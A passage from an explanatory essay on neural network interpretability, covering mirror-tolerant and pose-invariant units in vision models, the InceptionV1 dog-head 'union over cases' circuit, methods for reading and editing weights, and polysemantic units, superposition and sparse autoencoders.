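| CIFAR-10: small photographs of animals and vehicles | Yes | Strong |
| House-number digits | Mostly not applicable, as most digits are asymmetric | Very weak |
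| The same digits, half of them flipped, with their original labels | Yes | Strong |
| The same flipped and unflipped digits, with separate labels for flipped ones | No | Very weak |

The last two rows are the most convincing evidence in the study because they use the same images and differ only in the labels. A network becomes tolerant to mirroring when its task requires it to ignore mirroring, and this tolerance carries over to faces even if the network was trained only on digits. Classifying ImageNet's dog breeds also requires ignoring mirroring, since a beagle has the same label whether it faces left or right.

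Averaging over positions (pooling) doesn't make the mirrored pairs of snout units mirror-tolerant, because flipping the image swaps activations between two channels. A left-facing snout channel that averages 80 for left-facing dogs and 5 for right-facing dogs still has those values after pooling. Pooling only produces mirror tolerance in channels that already respond to both versions of some local feature. Otherwise, a later unit has to add the two channels, as in a union over cases.

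The low index in convolutional layers does not rule out mirror-tolerant channels, because the researchers compared activations position by position. A channel that responds equally to both profiles, but on opposite sides of the grid, counts as responding differently. A tester who records each channel's highest activation on the rendered head pools over positions, and could find mirror-tolerant channels well before fc6.

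For each of the 225 objects, Farzmahdi and colleagues then chose one fc6 unit with strongly mirror-symmetric tuning. The unit kept this tuning when the images showed only the pixels that mattered most to it, and lost the tuning when those pixels were removed. In a further test on larger groups of units, shuffling the important pieces made little difference. Matching responses to both profiles of a dog may therefore come from an ear or a nose, without any sensitivity to how the parts of the head are arranged.

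### The matching cells in monkeys

The study's aim was to explain how responses to faces change across areas of the macaque brain. In areas ML and MF, neurons respond to faces in particular views. In AL, which is further along, most neurons respond similarly to left and right profiles but differently to frontal faces. In AM, which comes after AL, neurons respond differently to different individuals, largely regardless of view.

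Farzmahdi and colleagues reanalysed recordings that Freiwald and Tsao published in 2010. AlexNet's last convolutional layers matched ML and MF best, fc6 matched AL best, and the fully connected layers matched AM best. For AL and AM, nearly all of the match came from the part of the network's response that stays the same when the image is flipped.

This makes mirror tolerance look like a natural stage between single views and full invariance, though not a necessary one. As the researchers acknowledged, earlier models had gone directly from single views to invariance. An untrained network also has some mirror-symmetric units by chance, but training more than doubled their number in the first fully connected layer under a strict criterion.

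### Familiar objects in strange poses

These results seem hard to reconcile with how badly classifiers can fail when an object turns. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 objects from ImageNet classes related to traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, in random positions and orientations. For the median object, Inception-v3 gave the right label in only 3.09% of the images. Changing the lighting made little difference.

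Most of the failures also occurred in other networks. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. YOLOv3, which also locates objects and was trained on a different dataset, failed on 75.5% of the misclassified poses.

Small turns could change the label. Starting from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, the researchers changed one angle at a time. The smallest change they found that caused an error was typically about 10° for turning left or right, 8° for tipping forwards or backwards, and 9° for tilting sideways. These figures may exaggerate how fragile ordinary views are, because the starting poses came from the random sample and many may already have been close to failing.

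Retraining mostly taught the network to recognize the particular objects it trained on. After AlexNet trained on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on them fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven other objects from the same classes fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The Toybox results also suggest this, since adding objects reduced errors more than adding images of the same objects. With the number of training images fixed, increasing the number of objects per category from one to thirty cut the error rate from 61% to 21%. Increasing the number of images of each of twelve objects from one to forty cut it only from 33% to 25%.

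### How tolerant units and fragile classifiers coexist

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of poses. Farzmahdi and colleagues turned upright objects by up to 90° either way at a fixed size. Alcorn and colleagues also turned objects upside down, moved them off-centre and placed them far from the camera, where they covered few pixels. To check their renders, they turned upright objects through a full circle in steps of 30° at moderate distances, and Inception-v3 labelled 83% of those images correctly. That figure is inflated, because they kept the best 30 of about 100 models partly on the basis of this check. Still, classifiers handle turns of an upright object much better than arbitrary rotations.

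The rest comes from the difference between a unit's activation and a classifier's answer. A unit can lose some of its activation and still count as tolerant, but a classifier's answer changes as soon as another class gets a higher score. Suppose an image of a fire truck scores 10 for "fire truck" and 9.5 for "tow truck". If turning the truck slightly lowers every unit that supports "fire truck" by 10% and leaves the "tow truck" score unchanged, the scores become 9 and 9.5, and the classifier gives the wrong label even though every unit has kept at least 90% of its activation.

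A classifier can also fail while its part detectors still work. An overturned bus still shows its wheels, but it also exposes its axles and underside, which may count towards another class. Alcorn and colleagues recorded the network's labels and confidence, so their experiments can't show which units had stopped responding. A tester could check the dog-head unit by plotting its activation and the network's total probability for all dog breeds against pose. If the probability falls sharply while the unit stays active, the failure is elsewhere in the network.

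### Newer models on unusual poses

AlexNet is a weak guide to current networks. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, urged vision scientists to stop using it as the default. But they concluded that people were still more robust than networks to changes of viewpoint. In one experiment they reviewed, other researchers searched for the viewpoints that caused the most errors. Accuracy fell from 70–80% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to below 20% for most networks and below 50% for the best.

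Larger training sets helped. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes very large networks as "quite robust" to such poses, including SWAG, which had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka and Abbas (2024) compared networks with people and found SWAG, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 brittle, but not Gemini 1.5. The earlier work had no human scores, which may explain the different verdicts on SWAG. In the 2024 study, people who saw the images only briefly did no better than the networks, so recognising an unusual pose may take extra processing time.

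Some failures come from the view rather than the network. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of nine vision models, distinguishes uncommon viewpoints from accidental ones, in which the angle hides the object's structure, as when a painting is seen edge-on.

Models that answer questions about images have improved quickly but unevenly. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether they can combine several views of a scene. On its real-world 3D scenes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 6%, Claude Opus 4.8 49% and Claude Sonnet 5 51%. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) uses turntable photographs, taken every 5°, to test reasoning about how far an object has turned. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded, scored from 35 to 98 depending on the measure. These scores reflect both vision and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about any particular unit.

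### 3D structure and left–right errors

Tests of a model's internal features are more relevant to pose-invariant part detectors. In one common test, researchers pick a point on an object in one photograph and look for the point with the most similar features in another view. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its vision transformer, trained without labels, found the right match 64.4% of the time, compared with 60.1% for its predecessor, DINOv2. SigLIP 2, which learned from images with captions, did poorly. How a model is trained therefore seems to affect how consistent its features are across views.

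*SeeSE3* (Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a camera's movement through a room can be predicted from the change in a model's features. Its measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A linear formula failed on DINOv2's raw features, with an R² of −0.28. After a small trained network transformed the features, R² rose to about 0.65 on average in three rooms. The same method didn't work on raw pixels.

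Those three rooms were favourable cases. Across 707 scenes from the same dataset, R² for DINOv2 was above 0 in 31% and above 0.3 in only 3%. The features contain information about 3D movement, but it is mixed with other information and often hard to extract. The experiment also moved the camera around a static room, which isn't the same as turning one object.

Telling left from right remains a particular weakness. *Geometry Matters* (2026) notes that features learned from flat images may confuse the two sides of cars, buses and animals, and adds information from 3D models to correct this. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, measured the problem on photographs with labelled parts. There, 32% of DINOv2's incorrect matches were swaps, such as a left eye matched to a right eye.

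Wang wanted to know whether the features identify the correct eye or merely the one on the same side of the picture. Writing *F* for the features at a point and *F′* for the features at the same point after flipping the image, he split them into two parts:

even part = (F + F′) / 2

odd part = (F − F′) / 2

The even part doesn't change when the image is flipped, so if mirrored versions of a scene are equally common, only the odd part can distinguish a left eye from a right eye better than chance. In DINOv2, the odd part mostly tracked position. Selections based on it were correct 87% of the time when the correct object part was on the expected side of the object's outline, but only 20% of the time when the other object part was there.

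MARCO, a version of DINOv2 adapted for matching parts, scored 95% and 86%. Much of its advantage came from a trained step that enlarges the feature map. In a separate comparison on the difficult cases, accuracy rose from 34% before that step to 89% after it, even when Wang shrank the map back to its original size. As with camera movement, the information was already in the features, but simple comparisons did not recover it.

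### Partial, mirror and full invariance

The studies support different claims about a unit with very different strength. For a dog's head, the patterns would look like this:

| Tuning | Left profile | Front | Right profile | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pose | High | Low | Low | Left-facing snout units; neurons in ML and MF |
| Partial invariance | High | High | Low | Falling viewpoint shares in later layers, which fit this but don't establish it for single units |
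| Mirror tolerance | High | Low | High | Many fc6 units; the mug-handle neurons; neurons in AL |
| Full invariance over the tested range | High | High | High | Neurons in AM; weakly, the neurons that fired throughout the mug clip |

Mirror tolerance has the best support in artificial networks, because it appears in many convolutional designs and the training experiments identify a cause. Mirror-tolerant and fully invariant units both pass a flip test, so the most informative test of a candidate unit compares its response to the front view with its response to each profile.

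Full invariance in a single convolutional channel is much less certain. The clearest examples come from monkeys, and the network studies concentrated on whole layers or on units after the last convolution. A dog-head unit in mixed4b that responded equally to the front and both profiles would show invariance halfway through the network, while these studies mostly looked for it near the end. This is possible, because a channel can be invariant while its layer as a whole preserves pose, but partial or mirror tolerance is the safer assumption until the unit's tuning curve shows otherwise.

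## How the weights build an invariant detector

The weights into a unit explain its tuning curve. For the dog-head unit in *Zoom In*, the weights are the main evidence that the network handles left-facing and right-facing heads separately before combining them.

### From weights to small maps

Each weight between two convolutional layers has four coordinates: the horizontal and vertical position in the window, the input channel and the output channel. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) made these weights readable by choosing a unit, which fixes the output channel, and one of its inputs, which fixes the input channel. The remaining weights form a flat grid small enough to draw as a picture.

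InceptionV1's 1×1 convolutions add a complication, because they leave only a few "bottleneck" channels as input for the larger convolutions. In the 5×5 branch of mixed4b, 512 channels shrink to 24. So few channels have to carry so much that each one often mixes several unrelated things. Voss and colleagues therefore skip over the bottleneck by multiplying the two sets of weights. Writing *i* for the input channel, *k* for a bottleneck channel and *p* for a position in the window:

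expanded weight from i at p = Σ over k of (1×1 weight from i to k × 5×5 weight from k at p)

Suppose a left-facing head channel connects to two bottleneck channels with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and at some position those channels connect to the unit with weights of 0.8 and 0.5. The expanded weight from the head channel to the unit at that position is 0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 0.3. In practice, researchers calculate expanded weights with software, replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and measuring how much a small change in the input channel would change the unit's activation.

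A unit in this branch has 512 × 25 = 12,800 expanded weights, so the next step is to rank the inputs and look only at the strongest:

strength of input i = √(Σ over p of (expanded weight from i at p)²)

Squaring the weights stops positive and negative ones from cancelling. Multiplying the strength by the input's typical activation can also help, because a large weight matters little if the input is almost always zero.

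Each input then needs a label. Voss and colleagues mostly use its optimised image, which works like a variable name in a computer program. In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah stressed that such an image is a helpful name and some evidence, though not decisive. Anyone who doubts a label has to check it against the weights one layer further back, and so on towards the pixels. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, and that coverage was best in the early layers. Some inputs to a dog-head unit will therefore have no reliable label.

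The last step is to read the maps. Activity in the input channel excites the unit at positions with positive weights and inhibits it at positions with negative weights. Curve units have the clearest maps. Olah and colleagues found that strong positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are arranged in the shape of the curve, so the later unit responds to small curves at each point along a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve.

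### What the maps leave out

Multiplying out the weights ignores the ReLU between the 1×1 and the larger convolution. In the example above, if the head channel has an activation of 1 and everything else is zero, the second bottleneck channel sums to −0.2, which its ReLU sets to 0. The unit then receives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 instead of 0.3. This error is small, but it can be much larger when two inputs have opposite effects on the same bottleneck channel.

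Ranking the inputs also leaves out many small weights, which can add up. If the ten strongest inputs add 10 each to a unit's sum and 500 weak ones add 0.2 each, both groups add 100. Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much the small weights mattered. One way to find out is to recalculate the unit's activation on photographs using only the top 20 or 50 inputs and compare it with the real activation. For a candidate pose-invariant unit, it makes sense to do this separately for each pose, because the strong inputs might account for the response to profiles while the weak ones account for the response to the front view.

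Quicker summaries of the weights are risky for this kind of unit. One method combines all the inputs at each position into a single optimised image. It worked well for a car detector, but Voss and colleagues warn that it fails where one position responds to several very different things, as the centre of an invariant head unit's window probably does. Another method reduces the inputs to a few combined factors. For a unit that detects boundaries in both directions, a single factor can contain the detectors for both, and the same could happen with left-facing and right-facing heads.

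### The oriented dog-head circuit

The circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. Over three of them, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. They then feed into units that respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

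The essay by Olah and colleagues in the online journal Distill doesn't number the units in its text, but the pictures in its diagrams link to pages showing each unit's weights. Readers can work out most of the units' roles from these links.

| Units | Diagrams that include them | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 3b:303, 3b:404 | Overview | Probably the earliest mirrored pair |
| 4a:222, 4a:308 | Overview, head with neck, union | Mirrored heads |
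| 4a:234 | Overview, union | Another oriented head |
| 4a:325 / 4a:235 | Overview / union | Probably the mirror partner of 4a:234 |
| 4b:429, 4b:443 | Overview, head with neck | Mirrored heads with necks |
| 4b:384, 4b:431 | Overview | Probably another mirrored pair |
| 4b:418 | Overview, union | Pose-invariant head |
| 4b:409 | Overview | Probably a second invariant head |
| 4c:254, 4c:407 | Overview | Later units, probably also combining the two sides |

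The overview links to 4a:325, but the union diagram links to 4a:235. The numbers differ only in the order of their digits, so one may be a typo, and anyone repeating the analysis should look at both units. The text also doesn't state which member of each pair faces left. Running a photograph of a left-facing dog and its mirror image through the network would show which one does.

The union diagram shows four dog-head features feeding 4b:418, although the heads face only two directions. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, Olah and colleagues mention that the network has long-snouted and short-snouted versions of its dog-head features. The four inputs are therefore probably one for each combination of direction and snout length, in which case the unit combines different breeds as well as poses.

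All six 4b units in the table come from the 5×5 convolution branch, which produces channels 384 to 447 of InceptionV1's mixed4b layer. A wide window is useful because a head-with-neck unit has to compare the left and right sides of its input.

### Where each head has to be

A dog facing right has its head to the right of its neck, so the head-with-neck unit for right-facing dogs should respond to a right-facing head on the right side of its window, and the maps show this. As Olah explained in the 2023 talk, a detector for right-facing, long-snouted heads excites the head-with-neck unit only on the side where the head should be. In the map for the left-facing unit, the excitation is on the other side.

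The map is better evidence of arrangement than an optimised image. The image may show a head attached to a neck, but the map also shows that the same head on the wrong side of the neck would not excite the unit.

In the two maps into 4b:418, the excited regions extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at one point. If the unit accepted both heads anywhere in its window, both maps would be evenly positive. If each head channel is most active at the middle of the head, a left-facing head has to be to the right of the window's centre for its snout to be at the centre, and a right-facing head has to be to the left. The 5×5 window extends two cells, or about 32 pixels, either side of the centre, which leaves room for this shift.

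If the two maps are exact mirror images, the unit must respond equally to a photograph and its flip. Write *L* and *R* for the left-facing and right-facing head channels, *x* for a horizontal position, *d* for the distance from it, and *w* for the weights:

D(x) = Σ over d of [w_L(d) × L(x + d) + w_R(d) × R(x + d)]

mirrored maps: w_L(d) = w_R(−d)

Flipping the photograph swaps the two channels and reverses left and right, so *L(x)* becomes *R(−x)* and *R(x)* becomes *L(−x)*. Putting these into the first line and using the second gives:

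D after the flip at x = D before the flip at −x

The response moves to the mirrored position but keeps its strength. Adding a constant and applying ReLU don't change this. Pooling over positions can also make a unit tolerant to mirroring, but here the tolerance comes from matching weights between two channels.

Olah and colleagues call this an "equivariant→invariant" circuit, because the inputs come in mirrored versions and the output does not. The step from heads to heads with necks is "equivariant→equivariant", because both the inputs and the outputs come in mirrored versions and the weights flip with them. In one "invariant→equivariant" circuit, detectors for people and for dogs, which have no particular direction, feed two units that detect a person beside an animal, one with the person on the left and the other with the person on the right.

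These symmetries halve the work of understanding the circuit, because someone who understands one pathway can flip its maps to predict the other. A tester can check the symmetry by flipping the map from one head unit and correlating it with the map from its partner. Olah and colleagues published the pictures for the dog-head circuit but no such correlation, and they caution that one unit in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception.

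The algebra covers only flips, however, and leaves open how the unit responds to a dog facing the camera.

### A toy version with numbers

A small model makes the logic of the circuit easier to follow. Let *l* and *r* be the activations of a left-facing and a right-facing head detector. Each pathway subtracts the other, and the last unit adds the results and subtracts a threshold *b*:

L′ = ReLU(l − r)

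R′ = ReLU(r − l)

D = ReLU(L′ + R′ − b)

To include the arrangement of parts, divide the image into three cells in a row. A left-facing profile has a snout on the left, an eye in the middle and fur on the right, and a right-facing profile has the reverse. Each head detector adds 1 for every part in the right cell for its direction, subtracts 1 for every part in the wrong cell, and applies ReLU. For comparison, a simpler unit adds up the eyes, snouts and fur wherever they are and subtracts the same threshold. With *b* = 1, the results are:

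| Image, from left to right | l | r | L′ | R′ | D | Adding unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left profile: snout, eye, fur | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right profile: fur, eye, snout | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrambled face: eye, snout, fur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cushion: fur, fur, fur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Front view: eye, snout, eye | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both profiles on top of each other | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

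Both units respond equally to the two profiles, so a flip test couldn't distinguish the units. The adding unit also responds to the scrambled face and the cushion. Olah and colleagues were struck that InceptionV1 had not learned this simpler solution, which needs no left and right pathways, and were somewhat surprised that training could produce the more elaborate one.

When both head detectors are equally active, they cancel each other out. At most one of L′ and R′ can be above zero, so their sum is the absolute difference between *l* and *r*. Olah and colleagues refer to this as the circuit's "XOR like properties", where XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things is true.

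This seems to contradict the unit's optimised image, which merges several views into one impossible head. If two views cancelled, the optimisation should not have combined them. The likely explanation is that the toy has only one position, while in the network the union takes left-facing heads from one side of the window and right-facing heads from the other. If the two are far enough apart not to inhibit each other, L′ and R′ can both be 3, and D = 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, well above the response to a single head. An image of two heads sharing a snout would then produce the highest activation.

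The toy also shows why multiplying out weights across several layers can be misleading. The detector *l* affects D through L′ with a weight of +1 and through R′ with a weight of −1, so its expanded weight is zero, and the same is true of *r*. Anyone who saw only these expanded weights would conclude that dog heads have no effect on the dog-head unit. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector, which responds to a change from fine to coarse patterns in either direction. They suggest looking not only at the multiplied weights but at an input's effect on a particular image, or the largest effect it could have on any image. For the dog-head circuit, it is safer to multiply across the bottlenecks but read each step between the main layers separately.

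### The front view

In the toy model, D is zero for a dog facing the camera, so it would be mirror-tolerant rather than pose-invariant. Mirror tolerance is also the pattern that tests across viewpoints have most often found. The real unit could still respond to a dog facing the camera in at least three ways, and each would look different in the weights.

The inhibition may be weaker than the excitation. Suppose the head detectors respond partly to a front view, with *l* = *r* = 2, and each pathway subtracts only half of the other. Then L′ and R′ are both 1, and D = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, half the response to a profile. A tester can estimate the ratio of inhibition to excitation by comparing the negative and positive weights between the pathways.

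Olah and colleagues describe only the left and right cases, but there may be a third. If one of the strongest inputs to 4b:418 is a detector for frontal heads, the union also covers the front. Checking this would require examining the ranked inputs again.

The third possibility is that the parts of the head affect the unit directly. In a footnote, Olah and colleagues mention "more direct pathways" that bypass the left and right units. To add them to the toy, let *n* be the number of eyes, snouts and patches of fur, and *c* the strength of the direct connections:

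D = ReLU(L′ + R′ + c × n − b)

With *c* = 1, a profile gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 and a front view gives 3 − 1 = 2, or 40% of the profile's response. Raising *c* to 4/3 brings the front view to half. But the scrambled face and the cushion always produce the same response as the front view, because the direct connections in the toy model ignore position. Real direct connections have maps of their own, so they could favour a snout below two eyes. A tester who finds strong direct inputs should check whether their maps show such an arrangement. If they don't, the unit may be responding to frontal heads by adding up parts regardless of their position, which the left and right pathways seemed to avoid.

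The published weights are therefore good evidence that 4b:418 combines left-facing and right-facing heads, but weaker evidence that it is invariant to pose in general.

### A similar pattern in later work

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found something similar without starting from single units. He trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers, with 16 times as many features as the layer has channels and only the 32 strongest features active at once. Each autoencoder learned from about a billion activation vectors, taken from the ten most active positions in each image to avoid training mostly on backgrounds.

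In mixed4b, the features that depended mainly on the 5×5 branch responded to animals in particular poses or positions. Two of them, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, led to a single animal-face feature in mixed4c. That feature led to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. To trace these connections, Bozoukov removed the activation most closely related to a feature, found the activation in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to the most similar feature there.

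This supports the idea that InceptionV1 separates animals by the direction they face and then combines them, and it is one of the few pieces of evidence from outside the original team. But it doesn't replicate the dog-head circuit, because the union is a layer later and covers animals in general. The paper doesn't report how much each side contributes to the combined feature. It describes that feature as favouring animals near the bottom of the image, so the feature may depend on position as well as on the face. Some features in the branch responded to animals on the left or right of the picture, which is easy to confuse with facing left or right. Flipping a photograph changes both position and direction, so a tester would also need to move the animal without flipping it.

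### What later units do with the response

A unit's outgoing weights can be tested in the same way as its incoming ones, by ranking the units in the next layer by the size of their weights from the candidate, labeling them and viewing the maps. For example, in units that respond to a person beside an animal, dog detectors excite the animal's side of the window and inhibit the person's. A dog-head unit's outgoing connections should show a similar pattern.

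This test does little to distinguish a head detector from a fur detector, because both would be useful for recognising dogs. The positions of the weights help more. If a later unit responds to whole dogs facing left, a head detector should excite that unit on the left side of the window, where the head belongs, while a fur detector would more likely excite it across the whole body. The maps can also help test for pose invariance. An invariant head unit should have similar but flipped connections to the left-facing and right-facing versions of a later unit, whereas a left-facing head unit should excite the left-facing version and inhibit the right-facing one.

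### Editing the weights

This whole interpretation could look convincing on a diagram and still be wrong. As a stricter test, *Zoom In* proposes that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they change its weights. Olah and colleagues promised a later article that would analyse the dog-head circuit in depth and test their account this way.

No such article appears to have come out. The closest thing to a published result is a line in the slides of the 2020 talk, where Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is the expected result, but Olah gave no numbers in the slides. He also didn't mention how many photographs the team tried, whether left-facing animals were unaffected, or what happened when the team removed some other unit. The edit tested how a single-direction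 unit affects the network's final answer, not whether 4b:418 combines the two directions.

The original weights are public, so a tester could still run the missing experiment. The table lists some edits to 4b:418 and its inputs, with predictions that follow from the union account.

| Edit | Prediction | Result that would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights from the left-facing heads to zero | The response to left profiles collapses, and right profiles hardly change | Both profiles fall equally, or neither does |
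| Remove the inhibition between the two pathways | Images with both directions in the same place activate the unit more | No change |
| Swap the maps for left-facing and right-facing heads | The unit still responds to both profiles, but its peak moves from the snout towards the back of the head | The peak stays where it was |
| Set the direct weights from eyes, snouts and fur to zero | Both profiles stay fairly high | Both profiles collapse |

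The last edit would also show how much the front view depends on the direct pathways. A useful control for each edit is an equally large change to weights from inputs unrelated to dogs. The tester should measure 4b:418 itself as well as the network's classifications, because other dog units may make up for the damage.

### Rebuilding a circuit by hand

The most demanding test is to write the weights from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for the curve detectors. According to the 2020 talk, the hand-written version had hundreds of units over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. The program built lines and small curves from edges, then combined them into larger curves by placing positive weights along the curve's path, as in the natural circuit.

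Most of the network's units belong to families of rotated copies, and one template provides the weights for a whole family. The researchers therefore didn't have to choose each of the network's around 50,000 parameters separately.

Cammarata and colleagues compared the hand-written units with InceptionV1's natural ones by showing drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations to both. They describe the hand-written units as approximating the natural ones across that range, a qualitative judgement that applies to clean, synthetic curves. The hand-written units were less robust to colour and texture. The proposed algorithm is therefore enough to detect curves, but it leaves out something the natural units do. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that fill gaps between the known ones, so the original account of the family was also incomplete.

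Nobody seems to have rebuilt the dog-head circuit. Rebuilding it from the pixels up would require hand-written detectors for eyes, snouts and fur, which are much harder to specify than a curve detector. An easier version would keep the network's own units up to mixed4a and rewrite only the weights into 4b:418. The tester would draw one weight map for left-facing heads, flip it for right-facing ones, set all the other weights to zero, and compare the tuning curves of the copy and the original on the same rendered heads. If the curves match for both profiles but the copy responds much more weakly to the front view, the union explains the profile responses and some of the discarded weights explain the front-view response.

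## When a unit responds to several unrelated things

Reading a unit's weights is much easier if the unit and its inputs each respond to one subject. Optimised images alone can't establish this, because they show mixtures both for the dog-head unit and for the polysemantic unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Under the glossary by Olah and colleagues, polysemantic units can also count as a special case of multifaceted ones.

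### Many views or many meanings

To tell a pose-invariant part detector from a unit that responds to several unrelated things, a tester can check whether the things that activate the unit belong to one kind of object and whether later units use them together.

Unit 4e:55 gets a mixed result on the first question. Cat faces and cat legs belong to the same animal, so the unit might pass as a cat detector, though not as a detector for one part, if it didn't also respond to car fronts. But this judgement depends on the tester's categories, and a category that people have no word for may still be useful to a network.

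The second question avoids this problem, because it concerns what the network does with the response. Each weight from 4e:55 to a unit in mixed5a has the same value whatever activated 4e:55. If cat faces excite a later cat unit through 4e:55, car fronts excite it too, unless other inputs cancel the effect. The tester can check whether they do:

1. Rank the units in mixed5a by their weights from 4e:55 and keep the ten or so with the largest positive weights.
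2. Collect photographs of cat faces, cat legs and car fronts that activate 4e:55 about equally.
3. Record how strongly each of the later units responds to each group of photographs.

If some of the later units respond to cats and others to cars, the network treats cats and cars as separate things that share a unit. For a pose-invariant dog-head unit, mostly the same later units should respond to left and right profiles. A few may respond to only one side because they detect whole dogs facing that way, so the tester should label what each later unit detects as well as compare responses. Olah and colleagues list what activates 4e:55 but don't report such a comparison.

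### Cars stored in dog units

Unit 4c:447 is a car detector that responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. Its signal spreads across dog-detecting units in mixed4d.

The network first detects cars cleanly and then mixes that signal with others, so the mixed units do not simply reflect a failure to separate cars from dogs. This is why Olah and colleagues regard such units as "in some sense, deliberate".

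Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has units because the features' directions don't need to be exactly at right angles. A layer with *n* units can have only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored this way interfere with one another slightly, which does little harm if only a few are active at once.

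A small invented example shows both the saving and its cost. Unit 1 responds to any dog's head, and unit 2 responds to poodles and cars. With *u₁* and *u₂* for their activations, the next layer can recover three features from the two units:

labrador = ReLU(u₁ − u₂)

poodle = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

car = ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

| Image | u₁ | u₂ | Labrador | Poodle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
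| Poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Labrador in front of a car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scheme fails only when a labrador and a car appear at the same position, which makes the next layer wrongly detect a poodle. If cars and dogs rarely appear together in the training photographs, the network makes few such errors and has a unit free for something else.

Distractors that resemble dogs, such as cat heads and furry cushions, would not reveal that a dog unit also responds to cars. To discover this, the tester needs a large random sample of photographs, including some unrelated to animals.

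A polysemantic unit doesn't prove that its layer has more features than units because, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a unit can have several meanings without superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features. If a dog activates the units at 2 and 1, and a car activates them at 1 and 2, both units are polysemantic even though there are as many units as features.

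### Splitting a unit by what activates it

One remedy keeps the unit but separates the reasons for its activation. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assumed that each meaning of a polysemantic unit has its own circuit in the layer below. For each photograph, they calculated how much each lower unit *i* contributed to the activation of the unit *k*:

contribution of i = activation of i × (change in k per small change in i)

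For a direct connection, this is the activation multiplied by the weight, as long as *k* is active. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Find the 100 photographs that activate the unit most.
2. List the contributions of all the lower units for each photograph.
3. Sort the lists into clusters with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns each list to the nearest one.
4. Treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" unit, and assign any new photograph to the one with the nearest centre.

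Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the layer before the classifier in three ResNets. With two clusters, it separated lipsticks from boars in one unit and hairy dogs from mazes in another. To score the results, they cropped each photograph to the region that activated the unit and used CLIP to measure distances between the crops, which should be small within a cluster and large between clusters. PURE did better than an earlier method that clusters the activations of the unit's whole layer, and nearly as well as clustering the crops by appearance with DINOv2. The earlier method's weakness is that a layer's activations also reflect the rest of the photograph, such as an aeroplane above the vegetation that activated the unit.

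PURE would probably split a pose-invariant unit too. Suppose a left profile contributes 5 through the left-facing head detector and nothing through the right-facing one, and a right profile does the reverse. The two lists of contributions are √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 apart. If a cat face and a car front each contribute 5 through separate inputs, their lists are also 7.1 apart, so k-means would separate both pairs equally well. K-means also always returns the requested number of clusters, even for a unit that responds to only one subject.

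Two clusters show that a unit has two causes, but not that the causes are unrelated. The CLIP distances should help, because crops of two dog profiles are presumably closer together than crops of a cat and a car. A unit with well-separated circuits but similar crops is a good candidate for a union over cases. The tester should also check weaker activations, since the clusters would miss a second meaning that doesn't appear in the top 100 photographs.

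### Learning new directions

Sparse autoencoders replace the units altogether. The autoencoder takes the activations *x* of all the units at one position, converts them into a longer list of features *z*, and tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

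x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = mean squared difference between x and x̂ + λ × mean of |z|

Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to make the loss small. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, so training favours descriptions with few active features. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of *W_dec* is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction.

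The poodle example shows why this can undo superposition. A poodle activates both units at 1. With one feature for each unit, the two feature values are each 1 and add up to 2. With a single feature whose direction has length 1 and points halfway between the units, the value is √2, or about 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty. An autoencoder with three features can therefore learn separate directions for labradors, poodles and cars from a layer with only two units.

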